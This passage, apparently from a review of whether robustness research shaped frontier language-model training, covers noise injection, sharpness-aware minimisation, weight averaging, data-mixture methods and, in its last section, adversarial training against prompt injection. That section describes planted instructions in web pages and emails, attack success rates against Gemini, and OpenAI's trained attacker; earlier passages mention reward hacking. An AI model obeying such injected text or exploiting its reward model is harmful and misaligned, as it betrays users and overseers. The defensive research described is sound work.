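The reported gains were large. The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's and picks the better one each time. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, won 29.8% of comparisons without noise and 64.7% with it. With three other fine-tuning datasets, noise raised the win rate by 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points. On one of these, it raised the 70-billion-parameter version's win rate from 75.0% to 88.8%.

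These numbers probably overstate the improvement, because models trained with NEFTune wrote longer answers, which tend to score higher on AlpacaEval. Jain and colleagues acknowledged the correlation but argued that length alone couldn't explain the gains. They also had some evidence that the noise reduced overfitting, since the Alpaca model trained with it had a higher loss on its own training data but a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, however, so the noise seems to have affected how the models answered much more than what they knew.

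The gains were also smaller in a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that compresses the model's weights and trains only small additions to them. With α = 5 and ChatGPT as the judge, they ranged from almost nothing for a 30-billion-parameter model to 6.2 points for a 13-billion-parameter one. Meta had trained Llama 2's chat version to avoid toxic answers, and Jain and colleagues warned that further training might weaken this ability.

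Other groups tried NEFTune. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) reports testing it on a clinical language model in place of the project's usual instruction tuning, with the best results at α = 5. The paper's formula puts α inside the square root. If the team's code did the same, their α of 5 would equal about 2.2 on the original NEFTune scale, so the two studies may not actually agree on the best amount of noise.

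None of this shows that a leading laboratory adopted the method. NEFTune came from two universities and a US national laboratory, and an experiment on Meta's weights doesn't show that Meta used it. The absence of NEFTune from a published training recipe is particularly weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, because it takes only a line or two of code and the developer might not think it worth mentioning. The amount of data is a stronger reason to doubt that NEFTune matters at the frontier. Three of the datasets in the experiments had between 25,000 and 70,000 examples, while the largest K2-Horizon model went through about 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning. A developer with that much data has less overfitting to prevent.

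### Perturbing weights with sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, perturbs the weights instead of the input. It looks for weights θ that minimise the worst loss within a distance ρ, written min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>‖ν‖≤ρ</sub> *L*(θ + ν). In practice, each update has two steps:

$$\nu=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2},\qquad\quad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\nu)$$

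The first step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes a new gradient at that point, goes back to the original weights and applies the new gradient there, with learning rate η. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so the loss at the worst point is about

$$L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2$$

SAM therefore adds a penalty on steep slopes. In a narrow valley, the slope becomes steep as soon as the weights leave the bottom, so the penalty favours wide, flat valleys.

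SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. It comes from research on generalisation, so its adoption would not count as spillover from robustness research.

Several academic groups have tried to reduce SAM's computation enough to make it practical for language models. *Bi-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on a common kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It uses two sets of these matrices, training one to reduce the loss on the task and the other to increase it, which supplies the perturbation. The same gradient can update both sets, so an update takes about as long as an ordinary one, and the developer discards the second set after training. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

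Another approach is to perturb only the last layer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* when training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Such training can make the preferred answer less likely as well as the rejected one. They trace this to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and SAM dampens movement along them. The method improved results on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and added almost no computation.

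### The 2026 test of SAM in pretraining

The most thorough test of SAM in language-model pretraining is *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, May 2026). The Carnegie Mellon University team asked whether the pretraining that gives the best base model also gives the best model after further changes. Fine-tuning a model on code, for example, can make it worse at predicting ordinary web text. The team called this decline forgetting and thought that flatter minima of the training loss might reduce it.

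The argument uses a standard approximation. After long pretraining the slope of the loss is close to zero, so if fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 10, the loss rises by 0.05. With a curvature of 2, it rises by only 0.01. A flatter model can learn just as much from fine-tuning and lose less of what it had.

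Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on between 4 and 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gave AdamW a slight advantage. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates, to compare forgetting between models that had learned the new material equally well.

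The SAM models had a similar or worse pretraining loss before fine-tuning, but a better one afterwards. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, an 80% smaller increase. SAM's advantage was smallest when the fine-tuning data were general instructions, perhaps because these resembled the pretraining data. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, which is encouraging for larger runs. It also remained when the team compared models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM wasn't helping only by training more slowly and thus avoiding overtraining.

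The results supported the curvature explanation fairly well. The SAM models had lower curvature in the direction fine-tuning moved them. The formula usually overestimated the actual forgetting, sometimes by a lot after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

SAM also reduced the damage from quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. In the longest runs, quantising the 60-million-parameter models to 4-bit weights raised their loss a third to a half as much after SAM as after AdamW.

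Using SAM throughout pretraining would double the computation, which would be hard to justify, so the team tried it only in the last tenth of training, as the learning rate fell. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. They then tested this approach on OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about one billion parameters, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training for 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM.

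Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse than the AdamW version, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks compared with 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, it had lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW version. The loss was 22% smaller after fine-tuning on a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller after fine-tuning on general instructions. For a music dataset, the study's conclusion reports no improvement, although an earlier passage describes gains on all four datasets.

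Under 4-bit quantisation, the SAM model lost 40% less performance than the AdamW model. Most of that difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM model from 42.5% to 35.2%. Without GSM8K, the average drop in score is only about 17% smaller with SAM, based on the published scores.

This was an academic test, not a laboratory's adoption of SAM. The experiments started from weights that the Allen Institute had publicly released, and Google and Apple helped fund the project, but that doesn't mean that any of them has used SAM to train its own models. The test model, at one billion parameters, was also far smaller than frontier models, and the experiments covered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of post-training.

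A developer convinced by these results might still not choose SAM. Watts and colleagues found that raising the peak learning rate, or shortening the final period in which it is lowered, also reduced forgetting. Both changes made the base model slightly worse, as SAM often did, but neither added computation.

### What recent language-model recipes use

The published pretraining recipes of the open model families OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Meta's Llama 3 have no adversarial step. Watts and colleagues describe the standard recipe for all three as AdamW with a gradually falling learning rate and settings chosen to minimise pretraining loss. This is good evidence that SAM wasn't used to pretrain these models, but it doesn't rule out noise in the embeddings during later fine-tuning.

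Specialists' accounts also suggest that no laboratory has announced a flagship language model trained with SAM. In 2025, the Bi-LoRA team described SAM as proven in small-scale training, but said the main obstacle to using it in their kind of fine-tuning was that it doubles the computation. In 2026, Luo and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to apply SAM to training on preferred and rejected answers. Both teams had good reason to cite a flagship model trained with SAM if a laboratory had announced one. Their accounts are weaker evidence about any particular family, such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Nemotron, and can't show whether closed laboratories use SAM without publishing it.

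## Did methods for distribution shift enter training recipes?

Several released language models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, used weight averaging in their training recipes. This is hard to credit to robustness research, because mathematicians were averaging parameters decades before anyone used the method to handle distribution shift. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for whichever group of data it handles worst, seems to have been used only in experiments.

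### How averaging weights can help

The general formula for averaging *M* models is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i=1$$

where θ<sub>i</sub> stands for all the parameters of model *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that model's share of the average. The result is a single model of the usual size. The older alternative, ensembling, averages the models' predictions, so the developer has to run all *M* of them on every input.

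Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Three training runs end at 0.7, 1.2 and 1.4, with losses of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16. Averaging the three values of θ gives 1.1, which has a loss of 0.01, lower than any of the runs. The errors partly cancel because one run ended below 1 and the other two above it. If the runs had ended at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, all above 1, the average would have had a higher loss than the first run alone.

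A neural network's loss is much less regular than this, and averaging two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a useless model. One reason is that two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so the average mixes unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to stay in one region of low loss, so developers can usually average them safely.

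### From WiSE-FT to model soups

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. Without training on ImageNet's categories, OpenAI's CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Training a new final layer on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered its average on the shifted sets to 71.8%.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT to avoid this loss. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes the old and new weights:

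$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The recommended setting is α = 0.5, an equal mix, when there is no reason to prefer another value. On the five shifted test sets, WiSE-FT beat earlier fine-tuning methods by 4 to 6 percentage points, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, the equal mix beat ordinary fine-tuning by margins ranging from 1.7 points on a remake of CIFAR-10 to 23.2 points on video frames, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the familiar data. Because the aim was robustness, the ImageNet gain is capability spillover, at least in a research setting.

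Much of the same team then averaged many fine-tuned models, without the pretrained one, in *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers often fine-tune a model dozens of times with different settings and keep only the best version. A uniform soup instead averages all the versions. A greedy soup starts with the version that is most accurate on held-out data and tries the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if it improves the averaged model.

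The team fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single version | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of predictions | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on the shifted sets, and nearly matched the ensemble, which takes far more computation to run. The two best single versions had almost equal ImageNet scores but differed by four points on the shifted sets. Choosing one version by its ImageNet score therefore leaves its performance on shifted data largely to chance, and averaging the versions reduces that risk.

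With ViT-G, a much larger Google model, the greedy soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.78% for the best single version. The gain was small, but it was enough to beat the previous record of 90.88%. The soup also raised accuracy under distribution shift from 84.7% to 85.0%. Researchers from Google and Meta worked on the project.

### DiWA and the averaging of reward models

A second group came to weight averaging through research on distribution shift, which they call out-of-distribution generalisation. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, called their method DiWA. They averaged models from independent runs with different settings and broke the expected error down as

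$$\text{error}\approx\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the error all runs share. Variance measures how much predictions change from run to run, and covariance measures how much the predictions of two runs deviate in the same direction. Another error term grows with the distance between the models' weights.

For 20 models with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the last two terms add up to 0.81, so averaging removes less than a fifth of the variance. If the covariance is 0.2, they add up to 0.24. DiWA averages models from independent runs because they differ more than checkpoints from a single run.

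On DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets that each hold back one kind of picture for testing, ordinary training reached a mean accuracy of 65.6%. Averaging checkpoints from one run raised this to 67.1%, and averaging models from 60 runs with DiWA raised it to 68.0%. Averaging within a single run therefore produced 1.5 of the 2.4 points gained. The previous record, 66.9%, also came from averaging within a single run.

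Averaging models from different runs can't correct errors that every run shares. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, colour goes with certain labels in training and with the opposite labels in testing. Every run learns to rely on colour, so the averaged model does too. Ramé and colleagues therefore expect averaging to help when the images change, but not when the link between an image's features and its label changes.

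Ramé later applied the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. It can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), for example by writing longer answers that aren't better. As training continues, the language model's answers also become less like the ones people compared, which is a distribution shift for the reward model.

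Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, tackled this with three steps that closely follow DiWA:

1. Start several reward models from a shared pretrained model.
2. Fine-tune each on the same human comparisons, with different settings and a different order of examples.
3. Average their weights and use the resulting model to score answers.

The WARM paper first tests whether averaging the weights of two reward models gives a model at least as accurate as the mean of their accuracies. For example, if the two agree with people 70% and 74% of the time, the averaged model should agree at least 72% of the time. This pattern held on unfamiliar test data. In summarisation tests, a language model trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automatic measure of preference. Averaging more reward models also delayed the point at which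 further training made the summaries worse. Averaging checkpoints from a single run takes less computation but gave poorer results.

Five months later, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averaged the language models themselves. Reinforcement learning can make a model forget abilities it learned in pretraining. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a strong penalty also limits how much the model can improve. WARP uses averaging in three places:

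1. During each run, the penalty ties the model to a moving average of its own weights, which shifts 1% towards the current weights at every step.
2. After several independent runs, the developer merges the changes each run made to the starting weights. Two equally large changes at right angles would shrink to 71% of their size in a plain average, so WARP averages along an arc that preserves it.
3. The developer then moves the merged model part of the way back towards the starting model, with the same formula as WiSE-FT, and can use the result to start another round.

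On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method produced higher rewards for a given distance from the starting model. It also required several times as much training, because each round needs several reinforcement-learning runs.

### Averaging in Llama 3 and Gemma

Meta used what is essentially a model soup in the post-training of Llama 3, which was among the most capable language models of July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged the weights of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings at each of three stages: reward modelling, supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferred and rejected answers. Meta cites three papers for this method, including the 2018 work on stochastic weight averaging and a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues that is almost certainly *Model soups*. The Llama 3 paper describes the averaging in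 one sentence and doesn't report how much it helped.

Google was more specific about the methods it used. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports averaging the models from each phase of post-training and also averaging models from runs with different settings, citing Ramé's 2024 work for the latter. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that reinforcement learning used "improved versions" of WARM and WARP, along with a third method called BOND, and that the reward signals included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. A reward model is not part of the released model, but its scores determine how that model's weights change, so WARM, unlike a separate safety filter, counts as part of Gemma 3's training.

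Whether Gemma 3 was a leading model is debatable. Its largest version has only 27 billion parameters, and Google designed the family to run on ordinary hardware. But in March 2025 that version shared ninth place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by blind human comparisons, with a preliminary score of 1338. It ranked above much larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3, but below several of Google's own Gemini models. Google says it designed Gemma alongside Gemini, which is weak evidence that Gemini's training also used WARM or WARP.

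The averaging methods' contribution to Gemma 3 is unknown. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 89.0% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 55.6% for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. But Google also changed the post-training data, how the model learned from a larger teacher model, and the rewards for correct mathematical answers. Any of these changes could explain most of the improvement.

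### Averaging during pretraining

Meta also averaged checkpoints at the end of Llama 3's pretraining, while lowering the learning rate to zero. In the one-parameter example, an optimiser with a fairly high learning rate keeps jumping from one side of the lowest point to the other, so the average of its recent positions is closer to that point than most of the positions themselves. Averaging can therefore partly replace lowering the learning rate, and the K2-Horizon team used it this way.

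*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this more systematically and found consistent gains from merging checkpoints during the long stable phase of pretraining. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that averaging checkpoints equally gave a lower and steadier validation loss than two moving averages that gave recent checkpoints more weight.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes weight averaging in a released base model. The developers averaged the model's last six checkpoints, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart and spanned only 8 billion tokens of training, and gave later checkpoints more weight. They found the merged model consistently stronger than any single checkpoint from that period. They say that averaging improves robustness and generalisation, but the work they cite is on stochastic weight averaging, so their mention of robustness describes a benefit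 and is little evidence of where the method came from.

### Does weight averaging come from robustness research?

Averaging weights within a single training run mostly did not come from work on distribution shift. Meta credits the averaging in its pretraining to Boris Polyak, a mathematician who studied averaging in 1991 as a way to improve optimisation. Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging for neural networks in 2018 to find flatter minima and improve performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

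Robustness researchers also borrowed from this older work. Wortsman and colleagues call mixing parameters a classical idea in convex optimisation. *Model soups* presents its method as an extension of averaging weights along a single training run. It credits a 2020 study of transfer learning, which was not about distribution shift, with discovering that models fine-tuned from the same start lie in the same low-loss region. Someone could well have combined these two ideas without WiSE-FT, just to avoid wasting dozens of fine-tuned models.

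WARM has a much stronger link to robustness research. It aims to make reward models reliable under distribution shift, and it cites out-of-distribution research as the reason to expect its method to work. Its procedure is nearly the same as that of DiWA, which has the same lead author. WARP has more mixed origins. Its moving average comes from optimisation and reinforcement learning, its merging of separate runs follows model soups, and its final step resembles WiSE-FT.

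*Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, treats Polyak's method and moving averages as special cases of merging. This is mathematically reasonable, since they all fit the same formula. But if the name covers every weighted average, then merging began long before robustness research on neural networks, and the shared formula can't settle who deserves credit for a particular use. It is more informative to look at which models a developer averaged and why:

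| Method | Degree of adoption | Robustness ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging checkpoints from one run | Used in a released leading model, Llama 3, and in other open models | Weak; it comes from optimisation |
| WiSE-FT | Tested by researchers at leading laboratories; survives as one step of WARP | Firm in purpose, though the formula is older |
| Model soups | Used in Llama 3; Gemma 2 used much the same procedure | Mixed |
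| DiWA | Academic papers only | Firm |
| WARM | Used in a released leading model, if Gemma 3 counts as one | Firm |
| WARP | Used in a released leading model, if Gemma 3 counts as one | Partial |

The methods whose use in the most capable models is best established are therefore the ones that least clearly came from robustness research. The method that most clearly came from it was used in a smaller model. Google also adopted WARM to address a robustness problem within training, so its use would be evidence of spillover only if it also made the finished model better at ordinary tasks. The 79.4% win rate on summaries suggests that it did, but Gemma 3's results can't confirm this.

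### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation has a clearer origin. Suppose 95% of a dataset's examples belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one. One model has a loss of 0.1 on the common group and 2.0 on the rare group, averaging 0.195. Another has losses of 0.3 and 0.5, averaging 0.31. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, even though it does very badly on the rare group.

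Group DRO, from Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prefers the second. It minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here *P*<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of examples in group *g*. The formula resembles that of adversarial training, except that the maximum is taken over groups of data instead of changes to each input.

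The Group DRO objective did little for large networks on its own. A large enough network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero for every group and the objective has almost nothing left to improve. The network can still fail on new examples from the rare group. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore used a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early. With these changes, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

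### How DoReMi chooses pretraining data

Developers of language models must decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and other material to include in pretraining. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, turned Group DRO into a way of choosing these proportions. The team, from Google DeepMind and Stanford University, treated each source of text as a group and trained two small models to set the mixture for a large one:

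1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Start a second small model, the proxy, and give every source an equal weight.
3. At each training step, measure how much higher the proxy's loss is than the reference model's on each source. Count any token on which the proxy does better as zero.
4. Multiply each source's weight by the exponential of this excess loss, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Then mix in a tiny equal share for every source.
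5. Update the proxy with the new weights, and repeat from step 3.
6. Average the weights over the whole run, discard both small models, and train the large model on the resulting mixture.

Suppose there are two sources with equal weights, and the proxy's excess loss is 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The method multiplies the weights by about 1.35 and 1.11, and after rescaling they are about 55% and 45%. The objective behind these steps is

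$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i}\alpha_i\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\text{ref})\big]$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of source *i* and ℓ<sub>i</sub> the average loss per token on it. Subtracting the reference model's loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. Without the subtraction, the method would keep adding more of that text even when there was nothing left to learn from it.

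The team tested DoReMi on The Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources, using two small models of 280 million parameters and a main model of 8 billion. DoReMi raised the main model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 points over the default mixture. With DoReMi, the main model took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy it reached after 200,000 steps with the default mixture. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation of the main model's full run, so DoReMi reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation in total.

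In the new mixture, the share of general web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from two large archives fell from 21% to under 1%. The large model still became better at predicting text from all 22 sources, including the ones it saw less often. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable sources need few examples, which leaves more of the mixture for text the model learns more from.

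But the default mixture may have been easy to beat, since The Pile's creators had set it by rules of thumb. The team also tried DoReMi on the dataset behind GLaM, an earlier Google model, whose developers had tuned the mixture using results on actual tasks. After two rounds, DoReMi only matched that mixture. This is still useful, because DoReMi needed no information about the tasks, and tuning can require training many models. The result suggests, though, that much of the 6.5-point gain came from replacing a poor mixture, which another method might have done equally well.

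The mixture DoReMi produces also depends on the small model used as a proxy. A proxy with one billion parameters added the most weight to OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, rather than to Common Crawl. Several mixtures may work well, but a developer about to spend a large training budget would have reason to check DoReMi's mixture with further trials.

### How Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chose their data

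Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 by trial. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used scaling laws, curves fitted to the results of small runs, to predict how a large model would perform. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and checked its benchmark scores. To judge a small new dataset, Meta took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset.

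Google also tested candidate mixtures for Gemma 2 and chose the final one through ablations, which compare models trained with different choices. The approach was similar to the one used for the first Gemini. Google DeepMind researchers had published DoReMi a year earlier, so the company knew about that method but described a different one. This is fairly good evidence that DoReMi did not set Gemma 2's final mixture, although it could have suggested some of the candidates.

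DoReMi and Group DRO therefore belong at the second degree of adoption, tested by a leading laboratory. Both clearly come from robustness research. DoReMi is an unusually clear attempt to turn a robustness method into a capability method, because it discards the robust model and keeps only the data mixture. The evidence against adoption in leading models dates from 2024 and comes from companies that described their data choices, so it doesn't rule out use by closed laboratories.

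DoReMi aims to predict every source of text reasonably well, but a developer selling a coding assistant may care about some sources far more than others. This may be one reason to prefer trials. About 25% of the tokens in Llama 3's final mixture were mathematics and reasoning and 17% were code, and Meta added more mathematical data during the run to improve results in that area. On The Pile, DoReMi cut the share of GitHub code from 4.3% to 1.8% and the share of a set of mathematics problems from 2.0% to 0.2%, though the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

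## How do frontier language models use adversarial training now?

In post-training, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all train language models to resist prompt injection. This is input-space adversarial training, and it has reached the fourth degree of adoption, common across laboratories. No other technique with such a clear origin in robustness research has reached that degree. The companies' own tests show large improvements, but results are less consistent in tests that use attacks developed by others.

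### How prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for tomato soup. The page's owner has added a line near the bottom telling any AI that reads it to end its answer with the word "kiwi". This prompt injection works if the summary ends in "kiwi". The assistant should summarise the recipe and leave the word out, because the user never asked for it.

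A stray word is harmless, but the same weakness is dangerous in an agent, a model that uses tools to act for its user, because an agent may be able to read private email, send messages or spend money. The soup page is an example of indirect prompt injection, where the unauthorised instruction is in a third party's material. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the service's developer.

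Language models receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and don't perfectly distinguish the two. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that general improvements in the models had not fixed this problem. Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of Gemini by attacking them since early 2024, and some of the versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

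The three companies use broadly the same training loop:

1. Choose an ordinary task, such as summarising an email, and give the model the tools to do it.
2. Generate an attack, using another model or a search program.
3. Insert the attack somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of the email.
4. Let the model carry on with the task.
5. Check whether the attack succeeded and whether the model did what the user asked. Reward it for resisting and for finishing, and adjust its weights.

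Rewarding the model for finishing its task matters because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to open emails. Step 2 is the inner search for a harmful input in the min-max formula, and step 5 is the outer adjustment of the weights. The companies' methods differ mainly in how they generate the attacks.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind first tested a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. The attacker tried to make Gemini send invented private information, such as a passport number, through an email or calendar tool. The attacker didn't know the information or the earlier conversation, so the same attack text had to work across hundreds of conversations. In every setting, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

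The team then built training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. Write a large and varied set of realistic conversations that involve tools and made-up private information.
2. Run the automated attacks on these conversations, and use the results to generate many thousands of successful attacks.
3. For each successful attack, run the model again with a warning in its prompt not to reveal private information. Keep the answers in which the attack failed, and have a separate model check that each answer fits the user's request.

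Gemini wrote the safe answers itself after being given a warning. Google then paired each answer with the conversation containing the attack, apparently leaving out the warning, so Gemini learned to answer safely without it. Using Gemini's own answers kept the examples close to its usual style and reduced the risk of making it worse at other things. Google used the examples for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers.

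Shi and colleagues tested the new model with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could query the model and adjust the attack to it. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor Critic generate attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens.

| Tool and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
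|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the average fall as about 47%, which the table shows is 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The training seems to have almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, even with an unfamiliar tool. It helped a good deal against TAP with email but hardly at all with the calendar, where TAP needed only about 2,160 queries to reach a 94.6% success rate. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack in ordinary language and hid some of the training's benefit.

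A fixed test made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. It contained 1,799 prompts with attacks that the team had optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The test measured whether old attacks still worked on the new model, but a real attacker can search for new ones. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

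Even the adaptive tests used the same three methods that had produced the training data, so they are weak evidence of how well Gemini would resist a different kind of attacker. They also covered only attacks that tried to trigger a single extra action.

In the calendar test, a written warning in the prompt protected Gemini better than adversarial training did. TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 10.8% of the time when the prompt included the warning. Against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 6.2% of the time with the warning and 94.6% without it. But the warning may suit this simple test unusually well, and it could hinder users who do want the assistant to share private information. Shi and colleagues therefore consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, and recommend surrounding the model with other defences.

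Google included the data in Gemini's training mixture, so the method reached a released leading model by 2025.

### OpenAI's browser agent and IH-Challenge

OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. Its first target was an agent that can read pages, click and type for users of Atlas, a web browser. In December 2025, OpenAI released a new, adversarially trained version of the agent to all Atlas users (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

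OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could try it in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gave it an advantage over real attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning. It learned to draw the agent into harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

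OpenAI focused the Atlas agent's training on attacks that still worked against it. This is good evidence that a released product used adversarial training, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because OpenAI published no attack success rates for Atlas.

In March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published detailed results from a simpler set-up. They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's system message comes first, followed by the developer, the user and finally any text that a tool returns. The rule is

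$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\[2pt] B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of answers that would satisfy source *i*, and *B*<sub>i</sub> is the set still allowed after the model considers that source. The model takes each source in turn and keeps only the answers that satisfy it, but ignores the source if no answers would remain. Suppose the developer requires every answer to be in JSON format. If the user asks for a list of cities, the model can satisfy both by giving the list in JSON. If the user demands an answer that isn't in JSON, no answer can satisfy both, so the model should follow the developer.

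The tasks in IH-Challenge are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions. The higher-priority instruction might be to include a certain word or keep a made-up PIN secret. A short Python program checks the answer against that instruction alone, so the check stays valid whatever the attacker writes. Using a program instead of another language model as the judge also reduces the risk of reward hacking.

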